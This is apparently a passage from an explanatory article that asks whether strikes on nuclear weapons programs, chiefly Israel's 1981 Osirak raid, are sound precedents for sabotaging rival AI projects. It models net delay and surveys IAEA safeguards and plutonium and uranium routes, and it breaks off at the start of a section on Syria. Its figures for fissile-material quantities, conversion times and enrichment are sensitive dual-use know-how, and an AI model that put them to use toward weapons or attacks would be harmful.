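# Attacks on nuclear weapons programs as precedents for stopping rival AI projects

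## What is a preventive strike on a weapons program, and how can its effect be measured?

A preventive strike on a weapons program is a state's attack on a rival's reactors, factories or laboratories before they have produced a weapon. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007. Around 2010 a computer worm, Stuxnet, wrecked centrifuges in Iran, and since June 2025 Iran's nuclear sites have been openly attacked.

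These episodes now serve as precedents in an argument about artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and notes that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sketches a similar "threat of sabotage" regime. Its historical examples include the cyberattacks on Iran, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's bomb effort and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, goes a step closer to planning. It recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might step in to stop China from developing artificial general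 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide range of tasks. An exercise is far from a plan to attack, but it raises a question that the nuclear record might help answer, which is whether attacks on nuclear programs delayed or hastened the bomb, and whether the same causes would operate in an AI project.

### Prevention and preemption

The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as one that aims to keep an adversary from acquiring the ability to attack, and a preemptive strike as one that responds to an obvious threat of attack. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms used to set a higher bar for preemption, requiring "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". It described preventive war as based on a belief that war will come anyway and that waiting makes it more dangerous. The department removed the entry on preemptive attack in August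 2011, according to the Department of Defense's *Preemptive Attack Definition Removal*.

Much of the legal argument depends on whether a threat is "imminent". In late September 2002, about six months before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked his lawyers whether there was a meaningful difference between preemption, preventive self-defense and anticipatory self-defense. Haynes (2002) answered in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that the terms differ in ordinary usage but not in international law, where all three refer to force against an imminent threat. He relied on the *Caroline* case of 1837, in which a British force crossed from Canada into the United States and burned a steamer that was supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense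 that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

Few attacks on unfinished weapons programs could pass that test. Haynes proposed loosening it so that the threat need not be so plainly imminent when the possible harm is greater and more likely. But a nuclear weapon could always do enormous harm, so this sliding scale can permit strikes on a program that is years from building one. Defenders of the Osirak raid called it preemptive, and therefore lawful, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer recounts in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). Under the old dictionary wording it was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb with which to attack.

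Preventive strikes are a form of counterproliferation, which covers all active measures, including force, to stop a state from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Treaties, export controls and inspections are usually called nonproliferation.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found only two peacetime strikes in their dataset, Osirak and al-Kibar. Braut-Hegghammer counts three attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear sites, adding the 1942–43 raids on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for the German program. Because there are so few cases, and the count depends so much on the definition, statistical analysis is of limited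 use. The evidence has to come from the details of each program, such as what it was making and how far along it was.

### Two routes to a bomb

Designing a nuclear bomb is easier than getting the material for its core. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California ran a secret project, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background could design a credible weapon from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that they could. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) judged that most contemporary states could produce a blueprint for an early-generation bomb, although a reliable military weapon needs a proper technical team. It identified the major technical barrier as the fissile material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A state has to make this material, buy it or steal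 it, and making either kind requires large facilities that can be attacked.

The plutonium route to a weapon begins in a reactor. As the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) explains, a chain reaction in the uranium fuel releases neutrons, and some atoms of uranium-238, the isotope that makes up nearly all natural uranium, capture a neutron and turn by stages into plutonium-239. The plutonium remains in the spent fuel rods with intensely radioactive by-products, so operators dissolve the rods in nitric acid at a reprocessing plant and separate the plutonium chemically. A state on this route therefore needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and losing either one stops the production of separated plutonium.

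The uranium route does not require a reactor. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and 99.3% uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers link them in cascades of hundreds or thousands. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

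The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains that enriching uranium to the low level used in power stations takes a great deal of time and resources, while going from there to 90% is comparatively quick. Most of the unwanted atoms are removed in the first stage. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment, 24 are left, and at 90% there is about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. The number of atoms removed is only a proxy for effort, but most of the effort also comes early. A country with a large stock of low-enriched uranium has therefore already done most of the work needed to reach 90%, whatever it intended the stock for.

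Breakout time is the time a country with a working enrichment plant would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. It excludes the work of building the weapon, so it is shorter than the time needed to make a bomb, and the two are easy to mix up in news reports.

### What inspectors can see

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated body, uses accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Most states have comprehensive agreements, under which safeguards apply to all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan have narrower agreements. For these three states, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency could conclude only that the specific materials and facilities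 under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use.

The IAEA uses two measures to judge how much missing nuclear material matters and how soon it could be used in a bomb. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that someone could make an explosive device. The agency also estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

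| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide or highly enriched uranium oxide | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium inside irradiated reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

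The conversion times assume a state that has already built its factories, tested its processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They are too short for a less organized state. The quantities, on the other hand, may be too large. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the figure is not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often take it to be, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton weapon takes 3 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. Moore notes that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the IAEA is chronically short of money.

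Inspectors can monitor declared sites fairly well. They compare records with what they measure, put seals on containers, run cameras and take environmental samples. An operator who wants to cheat has to falsify the books, borrow material from another plant during a visit, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, all of which the IAEA lists as known concealment methods. Inspectors are less able to detect sites that a state never declared. After undeclared material turned up in the early 1990s in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency began to look at each country's nuclear activity as a whole. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the agency more information and access in states that accept it.

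Safeguards also do not assess a state's intentions. Inspectors can measure quantities of nuclear material, and the agency maps the paths by which a state could acquire material for a bomb, but it leaves others to judge whether the state means to take any of them.

### What an AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, one that aims to build the most capable models yet, needs very large numbers of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and data centers to hold them. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* (2026), write that developers can train a model on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, and that a single training run could soon draw up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. A rack of these chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, so cooling is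 a large part of the engineering. Vogt and Kollars describe data centers as large, fixed sites that are costly to build and depend on outside power, water and data lines.

The project also needs researchers, who know much of the method from memory. It produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, as the scarce input that states can track and withhold. The comparison works for scarcity, because chips and data centers, like reactors, are physical, expensive and slow to replace. Model weights, however, are a computer file, unlike anything on either route to a bomb. No body like the IAEA keeps international accounts of chips or training runs, and CNAS says Washington has yet to develop a way to track the inputs to AGI.

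### Net delay

An attack on a nuclear weapons or AI program can change how much work remains, how fast the state does it, and how much outsiders can see.

A strike destroys buildings that the state must replace, but it can delay the program by less time than the rebuilding takes. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models a weapons program as a network of tasks, some of which must wait for others. The longest chain of dependent tasks determines the finishing date. If a state will need its reprocessing plant in three years and can rebuild it in two, an attack that destroys the plant today costs the program money but causes no delay. To cause delay, an attacker has to hit something on the longest chain, or do so much damage elsewhere that another chain becomes the longest.

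Pace is harder to predict because it depends on people's decisions after the attack. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, describe how a state can finish sooner by devoting more resources to the critical tasks or picking faster, costlier technologies. A leader frightened or humiliated by an attack may do this. An attack can also slow the pace. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that strikes sometimes stigmatized a program and made foreign suppliers less willing to help, which hurts a state that cannot make its own equipment.

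The Belfer Center brief warns that attacks can drive a program to underground sites and leave the outside world with a false sense of security. A program's visibility to outsiders doesn't change its schedule, but it determines whether anyone learns in time that the schedule has changed, and whether the attacker could find the new sites if it wanted to strike again.

A simple model puts work and pace together. It is an illustration, and nobody should mistake its numbers for estimates of a real program. Suppose that a program has R years of work left at its old pace. The attack adds D years of rebuilding, also counted at the old pace, and multiplies the pace by k. The state now needs (R + D)/k years where it would have needed R, so

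net delay = (R + D)/k − R.

A positive result means the attack delayed the bomb, and a negative result means it hastened it. The result is zero when k = 1 + D/R.

If an attack destroys three years' worth of work in a young program with ten years left, and the state then works 1.5 times as fast (k = 1.5), the remaining thirteen years of work take about 8.7 years. The bomb arrives about 1.3 years sooner than it would have without the attack. If a program with one year left loses one year's work and speeds up by the same factor, the remaining two years of work take sixteen months, and the bomb arrives four months later than it would have without the attack.

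Splitting the formula into D/k − R(1 − 1/k) explains the difference. The first term is the time the state spends rebuilding, and the second is the time it saves on work it had to do anyway. The young program spends two years rebuilding and saves 3.3 years on the rest. The nearly finished program has only one year of work left from before the attack, so it saves only four months there. A 30% increase in pace is enough to cancel the delay from the attack on the young program, while the older one would have to double its pace.

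The pattern of early strikes backfiring and late ones working holds only if D and k are the same at every stage of a program, and there are good reasons to expect that they aren't. Braut-Hegghammer argues that a state with advanced technology rebuilds faster than a beginner, and that its elites have more invested in carrying on. A beginner may decide that starting again demands too much, and may struggle to find a supplier, so it could have a large D and a k below 1. If the young program slows to 0.8 of its old pace, the same three years of damage delay the bomb by more than six years. Whether an early strike succeeds or backfires depends mostly on k, which is the quantity an attacker knows least about at the time of the strike.

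*Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a contest between a proliferator who wants a first batch of weapons as quickly as possible and an interdictor who wants to delay it as long as possible. In this model, an attack can delay the weapons but cannot backfire by hastening them, because the proliferator is already working as fast as its resources allow. An attack can hasten a bomb only if the program had slack beforehand, such as money the leadership had not committed or scientists it had left on other work. So one thing to look for in each historical case is how hard the state was trying to build a bomb before the attack.

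Under this model, early damage claims also deserve caution. When an official announces within days that a strike set a program back two years, the figure is at best an estimate of D, because nobody has yet seen how the state will respond. Even decades later, measuring net delay requires comparing what happened with how the program would have gone without the attack. Historians can reconstruct much of this from captured documents, inspectors' records and scientists' memoirs, where those exist.

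### States that have not decided

The formula needs a value for R, but some states have none. A hedging state builds the ability to make a weapon without having decided to make one. Vipin Narang argues in *Seeking the Bomb* that states follow several different strategies toward nuclear weapons and seldom resemble the Manhattan Project, the American crash program of the Second World War. An older overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) shows how hedging looks from outside. It described Iran as nearing the capability to make weapons material, while it was uncertain whether Iran's leaders would ever order weapons.

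If a state has not decided to build a bomb, an attack has no bomb project to delay and may instead prompt the state to start one. Braut-Hegghammer made this point about Iran in 2011. She judged that Iran could produce fissile material but that its elite seemed to lack agreement on building a bomb, and that an attack might create that agreement.

For hedging states, what matters is how an attack changes the probability that they build a weapon. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two of ten hedging states would eventually have built one if left alone, and that attacking all ten would raise the number to six. In the two states that were going to build anyway, the attack may delay a weapon, and the formula applies from the day they would have decided to build. In the other four, the attack leads to a bomb that would never have existed, and the years they spend rebuilding do not make up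 for that. If the attack instead frightens both would-be builders into giving up, it has done better than any delay. To predict which outcome is likely, an attacker must judge what a foreign leadership has decided and what it would decide under attack, neither of which appears in inspection reports.

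## Did the 1981 strike on Osirak delay Iraq's bomb program or speed it up?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French engineers were building at Tuwaitha, about ten miles southeast of Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought a US-led coalition ten years later. Testimony from Iraqi scientists and records captured after the 2003 invasion have made it much harder to credit the strike for this, as many people did after the war.

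### The reactor and its safeguards

Iraq had run a small Soviet-supplied research reactor since 1968. It soon joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for civilian technology. Around the end of 1974 it began negotiating with France for a larger reactor. Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq first asked for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France declined and in 1975 sold Iraq a 70-megawatt reactor for testing materials and a much smaller one. The larger reactor's core sat in a pool of ordinary water, a design that leaves relatively few spare neutrons for turning uranium into plutonium. Italy supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians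 can handle radioactive fuel and, in principle, separate plutonium from it.

In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called Iraq's purchase of the reactor "the first actual step" toward an Arab atomic bomb, whatever its declared purpose.

The fuel itself was also a worry because the contract promised uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapons grade. In the late 1970s, French engineers developed a substitute called Caramel, which was enriched to about 7% and useless for a bomb, and France tried to supply that instead. Iraq refused, and Caramel was not yet commercially available, so France shipped about 12 kg of the original fuel in 1980. It contained about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity.

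IAEA inspectors were to visit every two weeks to a month, and cameras would probably have monitored the reactor pool. French technicians were on site all the time and filed daily reports. The contract gave them access until 1989.

### Two air raids

Israel tried other means before the 1981 strike. Fuhrmann notes that in 1977 it approached Iran, then still ruled by the Shah, about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. Jeffrey Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025) recounts that in spring 1979 Israel bombed the reactor core in the French town of La Seyne-sur-Mer, where it was awaiting shipment. The explosion damaged the core, but the project continued. Israeli agents may also have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program, according to Reiter.

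Iran became more interested in Osirak when Iraq invaded it on 22 September 1980. Within days, Iranian F-4 Phantoms attacked Tuwaitha on their way home from another bombing raid. The CIA reported that they had hit "only secondary buildings". According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012), a post on the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, Iranian reconnaissance photographs passed to Israel were probably crucial to Israel's 1981 raid. After the Iranian attack, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

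On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and bombed the reactor, which had not yet started up. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's government announced the next day that Iraq had meant the reactor to produce atomic bombs for use against Israel, and that the reactor was close to operating. It also said that diplomacy had failed and that it had timed the raid to spare the foreign experts, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 84179* (2023), which describes a copy of the announcement in British files.

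All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted on 19 June to condemn the attack. *Resolution 487 (1981)* called it a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had been satisfactorily applied so far, and it urged Israel, which had never joined the NPT, to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. It also held that Iraq was entitled to redress. An Iraqi member of parliament sought at least a billion dollars in compensation as late as 2009, according to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2009).

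Israel's penalties for the strike were light. Washington held up the delivery of more F-16s, but its attitude began to soften within a week. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, by Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz, uses declassified documents to show that Secretary of State Alexander Haig argued for harsh words and little punishment. In September 1982 the American delegation walked out of the IAEA after a vote rejecting Israel's credentials, and it stayed away until February 1983.

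### Could Osirak have made a bomb?

To make plutonium in Osirak, Iraq would have had to take reflector components out of the reactor and put 15 to 20 uranium elements into the core, ideally with a blanket of more uranium around it. Estimates of the yield differ greatly. Reiter collects most of them, including one from Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article he considers the best-argued defense of the raid. The last column below shows how many years Iraq would have needed at each estimated rate to produce 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity. All the estimates assume that nobody would have noticed.

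| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 4 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | about 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | not given | 10–30 years for one warhead |

Reiter's first objection to the raid is that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium, and most of these figures support this. The reactor could also have run at only 40 of its 70 megawatts, and Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi scientist, later reported flaws in its aluminum pipes that would have cost some $25 million to repair. But it might still have produced enough plutonium for a bomb before the Gulf War. If it had started in 1982 and Iraq had diverted plutonium from the first day, Iraq would have had 8 kg in 1986 by its scientists' estimate and in 1990 by the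 CIA's. Only the Congressional Research Service's figure puts the date after the war. So the low output is not enough by itself to make the case against the raid. More depends on Reiter's second objection, that Iraq could not have hidden the work and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel.

His argument is stronger on this point. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods in and out of the pool, each rod a metre long and weighing up to 20 kg. Iraq would have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange the core and falsify the operating records. The reactor would also have burned more fuel than research needed, and France supplied the fuel. The CIA thought a blanket could raise plutonium output to 10 kg a year but strongly doubted Iraq could build one without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

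In defense of the raid, Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics of the safeguards argued that Iraq could lock inspectors out under a pretext, as it had in 1980, blind the cameras with a wartime blackout like the one it had imposed in January 1981, or work between visits. TIME's *Could Iraq Have Cheated?* reported that few experts doubted that a modified reactor could make bomb-grade plutonium. Israeli officials pointed to the hot cells and to Iraq's insistence on weapons-grade fuel. Reiter replies that excluding the inspectors would not have removed the French technicians, without whom the reactor could not run. Imad Khadduri, another scientist from the program, called secret production "delusional" and said that if Iraq had expelled everyone, it would soon have run out of fresh fuel.

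Declassified American documents released in 2021 also strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). If so, Israel destroyed a plant whose suppliers had made it very hard to misuse. But that protection was temporary, since the French right of access would have lapsed after 1989, when Iraq would have had nearly a decade of experience with the reactor.

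### What Iraq did after the raid

Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom the regime had held since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and that the aim was now to build a weapon in secret. Jafar advised against leaving the NPT. He is quoted as saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work took place elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing for quick repair.

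Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer dates the start of Iraq's weapons program to after the raid. In a 2010 passage reproduced in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2011), she writes that in September 1981 Iraq set up a clandestine program with its own organization and staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam. Iraq had none of these before the raid. In the summary of her account in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the earlier effort was drifting. Some of the technology might one day have served a weapons project, but Saddam had not secured a budget or an organization for one.

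Her fuller study, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), draws on new Iraqi sources. It finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, because without a reactor its scientists had to enrich uranium. The program was grossly inefficient, but the study concludes that a decade later Iraq "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability". In the net-delay model, the raid increased both the work Iraq had to do and the pace at which it did that work.

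Reiter writes that after the strike the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. His notes cite Jafar's memoir and Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who left Iraq, for these figures. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. The staff numbers, at least, have independent support.

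The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the invasion, published *Nuclear* in 2004 as one volume of the Duelfer Report. According to *Nuclear*, the new enrichment office had no more than several hundred people in 1982, and the program had several thousand when it ended in early 1991. Both sides quote its statement that the destruction of the reactor and Iraq's later failure to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s.

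France was responsible for part of the second of these two causes. Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for a new reactor, but France, under its new president, François Mitterrand, never built one. If it had, the raid would have cost Iraq some money and set it back a few years.

The Iraq Survey Group's chronology also weakens the claim that the raid set off a rush. Iraq studied enrichment methods through most of the war with Iran and took serious steps only near the war's end. In April 1987, almost six years after the raid, officials under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, were still studying what it would take to start a weapons program. Iraq began work on a large electromagnetic uranium enrichment plant late that year and on a weapons complex at Al Athir in August 1988. That same month, German engineers brought European centrifuge designs to Baghdad, which sped up a slow effort.

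So most of the program's growth from several hundred people to several thousand probably came long after the raid, when the war with Iran was winding down. The raid may explain why Iraq had a secret organization ready to grow, but it can hardly explain why Saddam waited until 1987 to expand it.

The raid's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Iran-Iraq war, which began nine months before Israel attacked. The Iraq Survey Group writes that Iraq formally began to pursue enrichment "not long after the start of the Iraq-Iran war". Saddam later told Iraqi officials that he would develop whatever weapons he needed against Iran. He had reasons to want a bomb that had nothing to do with Osirak, and he would probably still have had them if Israel had left the reactor alone.

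### The defenders' case

Many prominent people have concluded that the raid worked. Bill Clinton called it, in retrospect, "a really good thing". Dick Cheney, as defense secretary, thanked the pilots for making the job easier in 1991. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq's program by up to 15 years. In September 1990, with Iraqi troops in Kuwait, Israeli specialists told the Los Angeles Times (*'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*) that without the raid Iraq would already have made enough plutonium at Osirak for weapons.

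Peter Ford, an American fighter pilot who interviewed senior Israeli policymakers, concludes in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005) that the strike gained Israel at least five to ten years. He concedes that it did not change what Saddam wanted and may have strengthened his desire for a bomb. He also thinks that such a strike works only once, because every later proliferator has learned to disperse and harden its sites.

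Tamsett argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, where it ran into supply and engineering problems that it never solved. He adds that the money and talent spent on enrichment might otherwise have gone into secret plutonium reactors. Reiter answers that Iraq did plan such a reactor, Project 182, from 1985. It never got beyond theoretical studies, and the plan relied on heat exchangers, pumps and generators salvaged from Osirak. Tamsett also argues that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made it harder to buy sensitive equipment. That is hard to reconcile with Iraq's purchases in the 1980s, which included West German centrifuge technology, a German flash X-ray machine and a Japanese streak camera, an instrument that records very fast events.

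A different defense of the raid rests on archival evidence of why Saddam wanted a bomb. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) found from captured Iraqi records that he hoped nuclear weapons would neutralize Israel's own, so that he could start a long and bloody conventional war against it. Pulcini and Rabinowitz add that in July 1979 American diplomats told Italy of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability. So the fear behind the raid was reasonable, but that doesn't establish whether bombing the reactor reduced the danger.

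These records also qualify the claim that the raid gave Saddam his motive. He wanted a bomb before 1981, and in a recorded meeting with his advisers in October 1981 he explained why he had expected the attack, according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981). After the raid, he was prepared to spend more on getting a bomb.

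The scientists' testimony should also be discounted somewhat. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, notes in *Osirak Revisited* (2005) that they were unanimous on two points: Osirak was not part of a secret weapons program, and the secret program began within days of the attack. Men who had built a forbidden weapons program had an obvious interest in presenting it as a reply to Israel. Hamza, who had broken with the regime, said instead that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Hamza's reliability is disputed, so the best support for the scientists' account is the organizational record. In 1980 Iraq had no budget, staff or office for a weapon, and by January 1982 it had an office for enrichment.

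### Iraq with the reactor intact

Each side needs a story about what would have happened without the raid.

Defenders of the strike have to assume that, without it, Iraq would have diverted plutonium for several years undetected and then built a weapon by early 1991. The second step is as doubtful as the first. After a decade of work with thousands of staff, Iraqi scientists had still not mastered the explosive lenses that compress the core, the neutron initiator that starts the chain reaction, or a warhead small enough for a missile. They would have faced much the same problems with a plutonium bomb. Hamza has said that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 if Israel had not attacked, but a smaller and poorer program would then have had to solve problems that the larger one had not.

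Reiter argues that without the strike, Iraq would have tried to divert nuclear material, been caught, lost its fuel and had nothing by 1991. He allows that effective inspections might then have driven it to enrich uranium in secret, but thinks this would probably have happened later than it did. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* argues that the war with Iran and the resulting debts would have held the program back anyway. Both accounts seem more plausible than undetected diversion. Still, Reiter's makes Iraq a little too passive. Iraq could have run the reactor legitimately and in public view, trained its engineers there and enriched uranium in secret at the same time. It had a motive to do this before the raid, and it pursued secret enrichment afterward.

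The strongest argument for the strike is that if Osirak had run on weapons-grade fuel for eight years, Saddam might have had more material to seize in 1990. After invading Kuwait that year, Iraq began a crash program to turn fuel under IAEA safeguards into a single weapon. Safeguards did not restrain Saddam once he thought war was coming. The plan was to take the highly enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, enrich part of it further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges that Iraq had not yet built, and make a core. The stock included the 12 kg that France had delivered for Osirak in 1980, which the raid had left untouched.

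Whether Iraq would have had more highly enriched uranium without the raid depends on which fuel France would have supplied. By December 1981 France had decided that if it rebuilt the reactor, it would supply only Caramel, a low-enriched fuel. Some writers think the raid hardened France's position, but Reiter finds no solid evidence for this. Mitterrand, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, had taken office the month before the attack, and France might well have insisted on Caramel anyway. In that case, a working Osirak would have added very little to the uranium that Iraq tried to use for a bomb in 1990.

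If Braut-Hegghammer's "threshold" means a finished weapon, it overstates how close Iraq was. At the end of the program, Iraq had made micrograms of enriched uranium electromagnetically and was running one centrifuge on a test stand. Jafar expected the planned 1,000 centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough material for two bombs by 1995. In *Iraq's FM History*, published by ExportControls.info, he writes that inspectors found a program on course to make large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

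By a fair estimate, the raid left Iraq on course for a bomb in the mid-1990s. Nobody can say when Iraq would have built one if it had kept its reactor, because in June 1981 it was closer to keeping the option open than to building a weapon. The raid probably brought forward the start of an organized program, and there is no good evidence that it delayed a bomb. The claim that it hastened a bomb is weaker, because it rests on a guess about what Saddam would have ordered in the 1980s if Israel had not attacked.

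Lewis argues that anyone who thinks the raid slowed Iraq down has to compare the risk from a plutonium reactor under safeguards with the risk from a secret enrichment program, and he would have preferred the reactor. His comparison holds up even if both routes would have taken equally long, because other governments would have been able to see the reactor program.

### What ended the program

Iraq had no bomb in 1991 largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait before his scientists were ready. Kenneth Pollack, a former official on the US National Security Council, defends Israel's raid on the grounds that it delayed Iraq just long enough for the Gulf War and the controls that followed to end the program. This defense works only if the raid caused a delay, and it gives Israel credit for a war that nobody in 1981 could have foreseen. Fields thinks it very possible that, without the invasion, Iraq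 would have had a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s.

The 1991 bombing was far heavier than Israel's strike, but it still missed some of the program. Coalition aircraft hit nearly all the key sites, including Tuwaitha and both electromagnetic enrichment plants. They did not find or attack the centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya or the centrifuge plant under construction at Al Furat. Western governments had known that Iraq had a centrifuge program, but not its full extent. Outsiders learned only after the war that Iraq had planned to assemble its weapons at Al Athir, which the bombing had damaged.

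Inspectors had to uncover the rest. In April 1991 Iraq concealed the program from the United Nations, and at the end of May Kamel ordered his staff to gather the incriminating documents and equipment, which they moved from place to place. Iraq admitted to large-scale enrichment only after the IAEA seized components in June and July. It then dug up large quantities of buried equipment and handed it over for destruction.

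The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam ended the nuclear program in 1991 and found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. He kept many of the scientists in related jobs, barred them from leaving the country and later raised their pay. Several of his closest associates assumed that he would restart the program once UN sanctions ended. But he cared more about getting the sanctions lifted than about the bomb, and the expertise Iraq had built up since the raid decayed over the twelve years after 1991.

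## Why did Syria not rebuild after the 2007 strike on al-Kibar?

Iraq set up a secret weapons program within months of losing its Osirak reactor. Israeli aircraft destroyed a Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007, and nobody has found a comparable response, although Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another seventeen years. Since his fall in December 2024, inspectors have entered sites that he kept closed. They have reported a fuel plant, a hidden store of uranium and the remains of the bombed reactor, but no replacement reactor.

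### A copy of Yongbyon

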